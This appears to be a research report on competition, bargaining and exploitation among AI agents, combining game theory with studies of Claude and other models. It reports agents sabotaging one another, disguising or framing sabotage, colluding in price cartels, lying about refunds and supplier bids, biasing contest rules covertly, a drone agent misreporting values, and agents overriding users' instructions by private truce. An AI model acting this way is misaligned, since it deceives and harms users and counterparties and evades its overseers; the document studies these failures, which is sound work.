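Competition matters even when agents are only partly competitive. Suppose each agent subtracts a fraction L of the other's payoff from its own. At L = 0 it cares only about its own payoff, and at L = 1 only about how far ahead it is. If we split the payoffs into a shared part and an opposed part, each agent's objective becomes (1 − L) times the shared part plus (1 + L) times the opposed part, so raising L gives the shared part less weight and the opposed part more.

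A donation still costs A the amount c, but A now also counts B's benefit as a loss of Lb. When B donates, A gains b and counts B's cost as a gain of Lc. The result is another donation game, with a cost of c + Lb and a benefit of b + Lc. The threshold for reciprocity is the cost divided by the benefit, so cooperation can last only if

w ≥ (c + Lb)/(b + Lc).

| L | Both cooperate | Defecting alone | Cooperating alone | Lowest w for cooperation | Average meetings needed |
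|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.75 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.75 | −3.25 | 0.87 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 1 | no end |

At L = 1, the agents could sustain cooperation only if they were certain of always meeting again, and even then they would gain nothing from it, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0. At lower values of L, agents in a long relationship can cooperate despite moderate rivalry. At w = 0.8, for example, they can cooperate as long as L is no higher than about 0.64.

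Larger benefits also become much less effective at supporting cooperation. With ordinary agents, raising b to 300 lowers the threshold to 1/300. With L at 0.5, the same change lowers it only from 0.71 to about 0.50. The threshold never falls below L, however large the benefit, because increasing a donation's value to B also increases A's loss from giving it.

One competitive agent can be enough to prevent cooperation. If w is 0.5, an agent with L = 0 would be willing to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates, but an agent with L = 0.5 would rather defect at once. If the first agent knows this, it has no reason to cooperate either.

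Rivalry can also give an agent a reason to do harm. In Ng and Shen's market, punishing another agent lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would punish only to influence what happens later. An agent with L above 1/3 gains from punishing immediately, because 3L is more than the 1 it gives up.

### The relative-gains debate

Scholars of international relations debated the same problem about states in the 1980s and 1990s. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) describes the version students usually learn. Liberals hold that states pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever benefits them overall, while realists hold that states do and should pursue gains relative to their rivals. Joseph Grieco, a realist, proposed in 1988 that a state's payoff is its own gain minus s times the amount by which its partner's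 gain exceeds its own. Apart from scale, this is the adjusted payoff above with L = s/(1 + s), so s = 1 corresponds to L = 0.5.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less if the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The two drivers on a narrow road, for example, have no conflicting interests for L to magnify. At L = 0.5, passing safely is worth 0.5 to each instead of 1, but crashing is still worth 0, so both still want to pass.

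Snidal also argued that the concern weakens further with more than two competitors. In the donation game, suppose A cares only about its lead over the average of its rivals. B's gain of 3 from a donation then counts against A in full if B is the sole rival, but as 1.5 with two rivals and 0.3 with ten. When A and B cooperate, both also pull ahead of any rivals outside the exchange. The threshold therefore falls from 1 with one rival to 0.71 with two, 0.54 with four and 0.42 with ten, which is not far above the 0.33 for agents that don't care about relative position.

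This depends on whom an agent compares itself with. If A worries only about B, its strongest rival, nine other agents make no difference. Snidal conceded a similar point, that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, attributed the concern to the constraints states face rather than to a difference in what they ultimately want. A state that wants only its own gains still has reason to watch a rival's gains if the rival could later turn them into military force. Agents can be in the same position. If every unit B gains lets it do half a unit of damage to A later, A will act as though L were 0.5, even though it doesn't care about being ahead. A should stop doing so if something reliably prevents the damage.

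I find the obvious practical difference in what would fix the problem.

Protection against later attack is enough to end rivalry that comes from the danger Powell described, but if the rivalry comes from an agent's objective, its developer has to change that objective.

### When scarcity is not zero-sum

Competition over a fixed stock of resources is not always zero-sum, because agents may value the resources differently. Suppose two agents share 10 units of computing time and 10 units of storage. A values a unit of computing time at 3 and a unit of storage at 1, and B values them the other way round. If each takes half of everything, each gets a total value of 20. If A takes all the computing time and B takes all the storage, each gets 30 from the same resources.

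Diminishing returns create a different common interest. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of computing time, and an agent that gets x units has a payoff of √x. Any change to the split helps one agent and hurts the other, but both prefer an even split to a coin toss for the whole stock. The coin toss gives each an average payoff of 5, while the even split gives each about 7.1. If fighting over the stock would use some of it up, they have a further reason to settle.

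The proof also covers only two agents. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the donation game and loses whatever A and B gain in total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and nothing if neither does. The three payoffs then always add up to zero. A and B have the same choice and the same reasons to cooperate as before, but their cooperation is now collusion against C. In a zero-sum game, then, the agents can't all gain, but if there are three or more, some can still gain together. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) notes that the split into shared and opposed parts extends to more players, but that zero-sum games among them have no simple minimax value.

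### Agents with incompatible tasks

In the August 2026 study that described agents all defecting at once, Anthropic also tested agents that couldn't all succeed at their tasks. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some agents disguised what they were doing or made it look as if another agent had done it.

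Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. Some never settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98% ended in a truce.

That figure is a poor measure of restraint. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, an agent won by force, then reversed its actions and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

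Agents that each want only to see the software in their own language still have a reason to cooperate. Their payoffs don't add up to a constant, because they can fight until nobody has a working program. One Mythos Preview agent weighed locking out its rivals against "an infinite deploy war" that would make the live system unusable. Suppose three agents are evenly matched and a quarter of fights end with no working program. Each agent then has a 1/4 chance of success if they fight, and a 1/3 chance if they hold a fair contest and accept the result.

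In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held such a contest, comparing how well the software performed in each language. They all had an interest in holding it, but their interests conflicted over the rules. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen picking metrics that suited it.

Avoiding a ruinous fight doesn't explain why the losers accepted the result. Nothing forced them to, and an agent that cared only about its own language might have done better to resume the fight. In other truces, agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. The most likely explanation is that the agents also wanted something beyond their tasks, such as a working system or an outcome that the people in charge would approve of. That would give them a shared objective even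 though their instructions conflicted. Three copies of one model are probably more likely to share such an objective than agents from different companies, but Anthropic didn't test mixed groups.

A truce may still not be what the users want. The agents that lost the tournaments abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement they all negotiated among themselves. Asking a human avoids this problem, because someone with authority over all three tasks can decide which one should go ahead.

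### Competitive training and Vending-Bench Arena

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that competitive training could encourage conflict, attempts to gain power over other agents, and exploitation. A related risk arises when developers train several agents on a joint task and reward each for its apparent contribution. If the total credit is fixed, dividing it is zero-sum even though the task is shared, and an agent can gain by claiming others' work or by hiding its own so that nobody can build on it.

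Anderson's example of competitive conduct comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which several models run competing vending machines. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

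Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 links part of this to training. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, and Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior. Anthropic left it out for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs then found no instance of the earlier deception or power-seeking. Anderson's statement that the behaviors disappeared is true of all of them except price-fixing. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often, and in one run raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude.

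The change seems to have reduced how much money the model made. In the single-player version of the test, where a model starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its highest effort setting, while Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992. At the lower High setting, the figures were $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. So the same training may have taught Opus 4.7 both to resist exploitation and to practice it. Honesty and gullibility explain at most part of the drop, because Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and kept rewriting its strategy notes, and the two models differ in more than this one part of their training.

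The conduct soon returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, the next model in the Opus line, invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

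Little of this amounts to zero-sum behavior. Cheating a customer or a supplier raises an agent's balance whether or not it has rivals. A cartel of all the sellers makes sense only if they can gain together, in this case at their customers' expense. The training may therefore have made the models more likely to exploit others for profit without giving them the goal of getting ahead of their rivals.

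A run from July 2026 is harder to interpret. Reece (2026) quotes an account in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and after the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly among the sellers if prices are equal. Each seller would earn $19.50 a day by keeping the agreement, while Sol would earn $57.60 a day by undercutting it by a cent, until the others responded. Vending Times (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi.

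Undercutting benefits both an agent that wants money and one that wants to beat its rivals, so it doesn't show which goal an agent has. Giving up $1 to cost a rival $3, with no prospect of earning the dollar back, would be much better evidence of a competitive objective. Opus 4.8's threats to start a price war aren't evidence of this kind, because it made them to get a rival to return to the agreed price.

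## How bargaining power divides the gains

Agents that can gain from a deal still have opposed interests over how to divide the gain. If A and B can produce 100 together, every unit A keeps is one B doesn't get, though both prefer a deal to none.

### The Nash bargaining solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard prediction of where two such agents will settle. It measures each side's gain from what that side would get without an agreement, and lists four conditions that a settlement between rational bargainers should meet. No other possible settlement should give one side more without giving the other less. Two sides in identical positions should gain equally. Removing possible settlements that the agents wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the outcome, and neither should changing the units used for either side's payoff. Nash proved that only the settlement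 with the largest product of the two gains meets all four conditions.

When two sides divide money, each first gets the equivalent of its outside option. Either could gain any part of what remains, so their positions are identical and they split the remainder equally. Suppose they have 100 to divide. If each has an outside option of 20, 60 remains and each gets 20 + 30 = 50. If A's outside option is 60 and B's is 0, 40 remains, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. The same rule gives the hot-dog sellers in Kalai and Kalai's example $440 and $240, from outside options of $300 and $100, and gives each agent 2 in the donation game.

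A's stronger position earns it 30 more, but the agents still produce 100, and B still has a reason to accept because 20 is better than 0. This kind of power changes how the 100 is split but doesn't prevent the deal. The agents have no reason to make a deal only if their outside options add up to more than 100, because they are then better off apart.

Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Suppose both outside options are 0, A cares only about its average winnings, and B's payoff from x units is √x, so B dislikes gambling. The product of the gains is then largest when B gets about 33 units and A gets about 67. B settles for less because it is less willing to risk a breakdown in bargaining.

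The 80/20 split does not fit every negotiation. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option should affect the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it. Two equally patient agents would then split 100 evenly even if A could get 40 elsewhere. If A could get 60 elsewhere, B would have to offer just 60 to keep A from leaving, and the split would be 60/40. Their experiment with human bargainers favored this prediction over the conventional one. The 80/20 split fits better when talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, or when A collects its 60 while the bargaining continues.

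### Threats

Nash's first paper assumed that neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the sides can threaten each other. For example, A, whose outside option is 60, might also be able to damage B if the talks fail.

| Damage A can do to B | B's outside option | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
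| 20 | −20 | 90 | 10 |
| 40 | −40 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | −60 | 110 | −10 |

The ability to do 20 of damage is worth 10 to A, even if A never uses it. A would therefore pay up to 10 to acquire it for one deal, and up to 100 if it expected ten such deals. This spending adds nothing to the 100 that the agents produce.

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the agent that made it. If A's threat would lower A's own payoff by t and B's by h, it shifts (h − t)/2 from B to A, so it helps A only if it would hurt B more than A. If A alone could give up 1 to destroy 3 of B's payoff, as in Ng and Shen's market, the split in the donation game would move from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1. If B could do the same, the threats would cancel out.

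That makes an arms race likely. Suppose both agents start with outside options of 20, and each can spend 6 to gain the ability to do 20 of damage to the other. If only A does so, A ends with 60 − 6 = 54 and B with 40. If both do, the split returns to 50/50 and each ends with 44. Spending the 6 is better whatever the other agent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up 6 worse off than if neither could make threats.

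B may not believe the threat, because once the talks have failed, carrying it out would only leave A worse off. Nash recognized this problem and assumed "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments" (quoted in Serrano 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*). *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) analyzes the victim's choice between complying and resisting when the threatener may or may not punish. Suppose A demands 90 but, if it is bluffing, will accept the 80/20 split when B resists. B gets 10 by complying. By resisting, it gets 20 if A is bluffing and −20 if A isn't, so it should resist unless it thinks the chance of punishment is at least 1/4.

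An agent can make its threats and demands believable by giving up its freedom to retreat. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic is risky because there is no deal if both sides bind themselves to demands that add up to more than the surplus.

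A representative with instructions it can't change has the same advantage if the other side can see those instructions. AI agents often negotiate without going back to their users, so it's easy to give them instructions they can't change. But the other side usually can't see the instructions, so it can't tell a real price limit from an invented one.

Schelling also argued that strength and intelligence don't always help. A threat can't deter someone who doesn't understand it, and a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. The threatened side can protect itself by being unreachable, acting before the threat arrives, or sharing the risk with others.

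### Where hard bargaining becomes exploitation

When A takes 80 because it has a good alternative, it is bargaining hard, and its only threat is to walk away. That would leave B where it would have been if the two had never met, and the deal leaves B 20 better off than that.

When A takes 90 by threatening damage, the extra 10 comes from force, so A has exploited B by that amount. B is still 10 better off than if the two had never met, which makes this easy to miss if one looks only at the outcome. Once A can do more than 40 of damage, B ends up below 0 and would have been better off never meeting A. (If A is strong enough simply to take the 100, it may not need to bargain at all.)

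Cases in which A worsens B's alternatives without attacking B are hard to classify. Suppose both have outside options of 20, and B's comes from another buyer. If A signs an exclusive contract with that buyer, B's outside option falls to 0 and its share falls from 50 to 40. A has broken no promise and used no force, and B still does better than the 20 it would have had without A. The definition used here counts this as hard bargaining, although A deliberately reduced B's share by 10. Claude Fable 5 attempted the same thing with its plan to make a rival vending business depend on it for stock.

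### Project Deal

Nash also assumed that the two sides are equally skilled. In Project Deal, the office market in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, Anthropic tested what happens when one side is more skilled. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

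Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or that the run whose deals they would actually carry out was one of the all-Opus runs. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

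Opus did better as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. Participants also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. Opus listed one lab-grown ruby at $60, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated.

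Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18 and to Opus at $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect Anthropic found for the buyer's model when it compared the same items, so part of the gap probably reflects differences in what was sold.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favored neither side, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. In the survey, they saw their results from all four runs without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out that the better model affected satisfaction.

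Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from those sellers' higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking prices.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. Every agent was a Claude model, and nobody had set the agents up to be especially competitive. Models were assigned randomly, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling. The evidence for an effect on prices is still fairly good, because the effect appears separately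 for buyers and sellers.

### Does the stronger model always win?

Other experiments have mostly also found that some models get better deals than others. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger Qwen models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers, and that the choice of seller model mattered much more than the choice of buyer model. In Project Deal, the two choices mattered nearly equally.

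*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year, measured how much of the bargaining range a model kept when it bought from suppliers. A model that accepted the opening quote would have scored 0.50, while Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so the models differed mainly in the terms they got.

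In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it earned $931 on average. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out longer.

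When models from different companies were compared, capability poorly predicted how much of the surplus a model would get. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and got 66.7% as a buyer. Liang and Xu conclude that a company's choice of supplier for its AI agents considerably affects who gains from its contracts.

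Patience mattered more than either. In the experiment, each round of delay shrank an agent's payoff by a percentage that both sides knew. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why this should affect the split. Each side has to offer the other only what the other could get by waiting a round. Suppose a round of delay leaves the buyer with 90% of its payoff and the seller with 40%. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and y the seller's share when the seller does. Then x = 1 − 0.4y and y = 1 − 0.9x, so the buyer gets about 94% if it makes the first offer.

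The models' splits shifted in this direction, but much less than theory predicted. When the buyer was more patient, the predicted buyer's share was about 91% on average across the conditions, and the models' buyers got 70.9%. When the seller was more patient, the predicted buyer's share was about 13%, and the models' buyers got 40.2%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, but all the factors in that analysis together explain only about 15% of the total variation.

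An agent's patience can come from its instructions rather than its user's preferences, since the user may not care whether bargaining takes two seconds or ten. Telling an agent to be patient is therefore an easy way to make the kind of commitment Schelling described, as long as the other side believes it. Instructions may have mattered here and not in Project Deal because an agent told that it loses nothing by waiting should accept different offers, whereas telling it to haggle hard changes its manner.

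Evidence that models use their outside options well is much weaker. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house that the seller was willing to sell for $225,000 and the buyer was willing to buy for $235,000. Human negotiators settled near $230,000. The researchers then gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. When GPT-4o-mini had details of the house, its median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller was stronger. o4-mini's median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was, the reverse of what theory predicts. In the original negotiations, o4-mini also invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for humans.

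The later studies contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models don't negotiate better, which was based on four small models from one company, too narrow a sample to support it. Market structure seems to affect even agents that handle leverage badly, since *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that every model tested did worse as a buyer when it faced a monopoly.

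The weakest agents can end up worse off than if they had refused to deal. Liang and Xu told all their agents to reject any deal that would lose money, but when models in the oldest and weakest tier bargained with copies of themselves, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract with an expected loss for one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for the three best models. Being able to refuse protects an agent only if it can recognize a bad deal. Most of these losses fell on buyers, who had to estimate uncertain sales, while sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs.

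### Unequal information

The Nash solution also assumes that each side knows what the other wants. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied how much a supplier knew about a purchaser when the two negotiated. The supplier knew its own cost, and the purchaser knew the most it could pay. The cost and the limit were 40 and 120 in one set of trials and 70 and 150 in the other, so a deal always produced a joint gain of 80. The supplier received either no extra information, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or that confirmation along with the purchaser's exact limit.

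The supplier's share peaked when it knew the limit, at 56% in the first set and 68% in the second. In those cases it opened with a higher price and conceded less. Huang and colleagues call this exploitation, but this report classes it as hard bargaining because the purchaser still got roughly a third to a half of the surplus.

In the second set, the outcome was worse when the supplier knew only that the purchaser was desperate, and not how much it could pay. The agents almost never reached a deal, and both lost their share of the 80. This did not happen in the first set. With only three runs per condition, neither result is reliable.

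Theory does predict failed deals, though. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 70 can make one final offer, and thinks the purchaser's limit is equally likely to be 100 or 150. A price of 100 always sells and earns 30. A price of 150 sells half the time and earns 40 on average, so a supplier that wants the highest average profit will ask for 150 and lose the sale half the time. Unequal information can therefore prevent a deal, even though unequal outside options do not.

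An agent can also use private information to deceive a partner. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, two simulated drones explored a grid, and one saw the value of every cell and reported the values to the other. Both were to maximize the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone misreported 72 of 128 values and made false reports in all eight runs. In one round, it reported that a cell worth 2 was worth 0 and that a cell worth 1 was worth 2. Its partner took the cell worth 1, and the informed drone took the cell worth 2. The team's total was the same either way, so the lie only moved a point from one drone to the other. This is exploitation in the stricter sense, because the partner was relying on an honest report.

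### Can users correct a loss they don't see?

Customers who get bad service can normally switch to another provider, but only if they notice, and a slightly worse price is very hard to notice. Anthropic's estimates of the price effects are based on 782 transactions, many of them repeated sales of the same item. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, and nobody could detect a $2.45 disadvantage from five purchases of different items.

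*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that such losses could add to social inequality, since richer people can afford better agents. It discusses two remedies that others have proposed. One is a baseline service that would give everyone a reasonably good agent. The other is to certify agents' abilities so that each deals only with others of similar strength. Strong agents have little reason to join a certification scheme, however, because they gain from dealing with weak ones.

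Switching to a better model may also help less if everyone does it. If one Haiku user in Project Deal had upgraded to Opus, that person would have paid less and sold for more, largely at other people's expense. If everyone had upgraded, most of the price advantage would have canceled out and they would all have been paying for the larger model, much like the two agents that each bought the ability to do damage. Some of that spending would still have been useful, because better models also find deals with more total surplus. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the best models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest 91.0%.

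Public tests could help users choose a model, but users have to know that a buyer's score depends partly on the seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus because the model was a very soft seller. When Qwen3-Max bought from Gemini 3 Pro, its share fell to 61.2%.

Large companies are best able to correct the problem. A firm that makes thousands of purchases can assign them at random to two agents and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. It can also have ordinary software check every contract for a loss before signing, which Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. Individuals would need someone else, such as a consumer group, a regulator or the marketplace, to compare agents for them. Without that, they could keep losing a little on every deal indefinitely, since they would see no reason to switch agents.

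## Exploitation inside a continuing relationship

The reciprocity that sustains cooperation in a long relationship can also sustain exploitation, even between agents with equal power, because an agent can reciprocate in a way that lets it take more than it gives.

### How extortion works

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. The player enforcing it needs to remember only the last round, and a partner with a longer memory gains no advantage.

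The donation game gives the simplest case. Suppose A never donates after B has defected, and donates with probability 0.6 after B has donated. If B donates in a fraction y of all rounds, A donates in 0.6y of them. Their average payoffs per round are then

A: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

B: 3(0.6y) − y = 0.8y.

A gets three times as much as B whatever B does, because B controls only y, the rate at which B donates. Both payoffs rise with y, so B does best by donating every time, which gives B 0.8 and A 2.4. Press and Dyson call the ratio of A's payoff to B's, here 3, the extortion factor.

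With full cooperation each would have had 2, so A has gained 0.4 and B has lost 1.2. The other 0.8 of B's loss goes to no one, because A withholds 40% of its donations and each would have added 2 to the total. A exploits B by betraying its cooperation in two rounds out of five, but this rate is low enough that B is still better off than with no dealings at all, and so has a reason to carry on.

Press and Dyson's example uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. To enforce a factor of 3, A cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. If B always cooperates, A switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. A's average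 score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 and B's is (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91, as in the paper. A therefore gains 2.73 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, three times B's gain of 0.91.

A can raise the factor by reciprocating less often, but with diminishing returns. In the donation game, A reaches a factor of 10 by reciprocating 42% of the time, which gives A 2.58 and B 0.26. A can never get more than about 2.67 this way, and as it approaches that limit, B's payoff falls to 0, which leaves B no reason to donate.

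Harsher extortion also needs a longer relationship. If the two meet again only with probability w and the extortion factor is 3, B gives up 1 by donating and gets back 3 with probability 0.6w. B therefore gains by giving in only if w is at least 0.56. The threshold is 0.79 for a factor of 10, and 1/3 for a partner that always reciprocates.

### Giving in or holding out

Giving in is B's best reply only if A's strategy is fixed. If A might change it, B can refuse to donate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

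When B refuses, it loses 0.8 a round and A loses 2.4. At w = 0.8, giving in permanently is worth 4 to B and a fair relationship is worth 10, so B does better to refuse if it expects A to give way within about four meetings. But if A has set its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", B's refusal only hurts them both.

Human players refused to cooperate fully with extortioners in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), which matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they played, but they earned less than the generous co-players did because of this refusal. Refusing also cost the participants money, though less than it cost the extortioners.

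*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. These people ended up cooperating about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one, and more than half of the extortionate programs scored higher on average than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in punishing a program that won't change its behavior in response. It also suggests AI agents may be able to extort more from people than other people can, at least if the agents' users can't or won't adjust them.

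Extortioners are also harder to discipline when they earn a bonus for outdoing their partner, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. In the donation game, extortion at a factor of 3 earns A 1.6 more than B each round, while fair cooperation earns them the same. An agent that cares about its lead therefore gives up more by playing fair than one that cares only about its own payoff.

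### Extortioners among themselves

Two extortioners can't both succeed, because each can gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing. In the donation game, each donates after at most 60% of the other's donations and never starts again after a defection, so donations stop within a few rounds.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*, used this to explain why extortion fails in large populations where successful strategies spread. They compared extortioners with players of win-stay, lose-shift, who cooperate only if both sides made the same move in the last round. With b = 3, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 3, their formulas give the following payoffs:

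| | Against an extortioner | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner gets** | 0 | 0.92 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift gets** | 0.31 | 2 |

An extortioner playing against win-stay, lose-shift scores 0.92 to its opponent's 0.31. But in a large population split evenly between the two strategies, extortioners average 0.46 and win-stay, lose-shift players average 1.15. Even a single win-stay, lose-shift player among many extortioners does better than they do, because it gets 0.31 against each of them while they get almost nothing against one another. In a very small group, games against win-stay, lose-shift make up a larger share of an extortioner's games, so its advantage in them matters more. With an extortion factor of 3, win-stay, lose-shift is sure to score higher only when the group has more than four members.

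Extortion can even help cooperation start. In a population of defectors, an extortioner gets 0 like everyone else, so extortioners may become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift players can then displace them. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise found that generous strategies, which forgive defections, replace extortionate ones in large populations.

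These results assume that extortioners have to deal with one another. They never do if they all belong to one group and their partners to another, as with sellers and buyers. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts that each played the donation game with 20 symbionts of their own. When both groups adapted at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When the symbionts adapted 200 times as fast as the hosts, the hosts became extortioners and gained more than ten times as much as the symbionts.

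How quickly an extortioner adapts matters because a partner that always cooperates tempts it to stop reciprocating altogether. Doing so would raise its payoff from 2.4 to 3 until the partner responded. An extortioner that adapts slowly keeps its strategy long enough for its partners to learn to cooperate, so slowness works much like the commitments Schelling described. A seller's agent that keeps the same policy for months might extort buyers' agents that adjust after every purchase, although nobody has yet shown this with language models.

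### Broken announcements among language models

Language-model agents can exploit one another over many rounds without any such scheme. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The announcements weren't binding. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. They saw their own ratings again when they planned the next round.

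The largest losses came in the diner's dilemma, in which each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and all split the bill equally. An agent always does better by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order cheap meals and only 2 if all order expensive ones.

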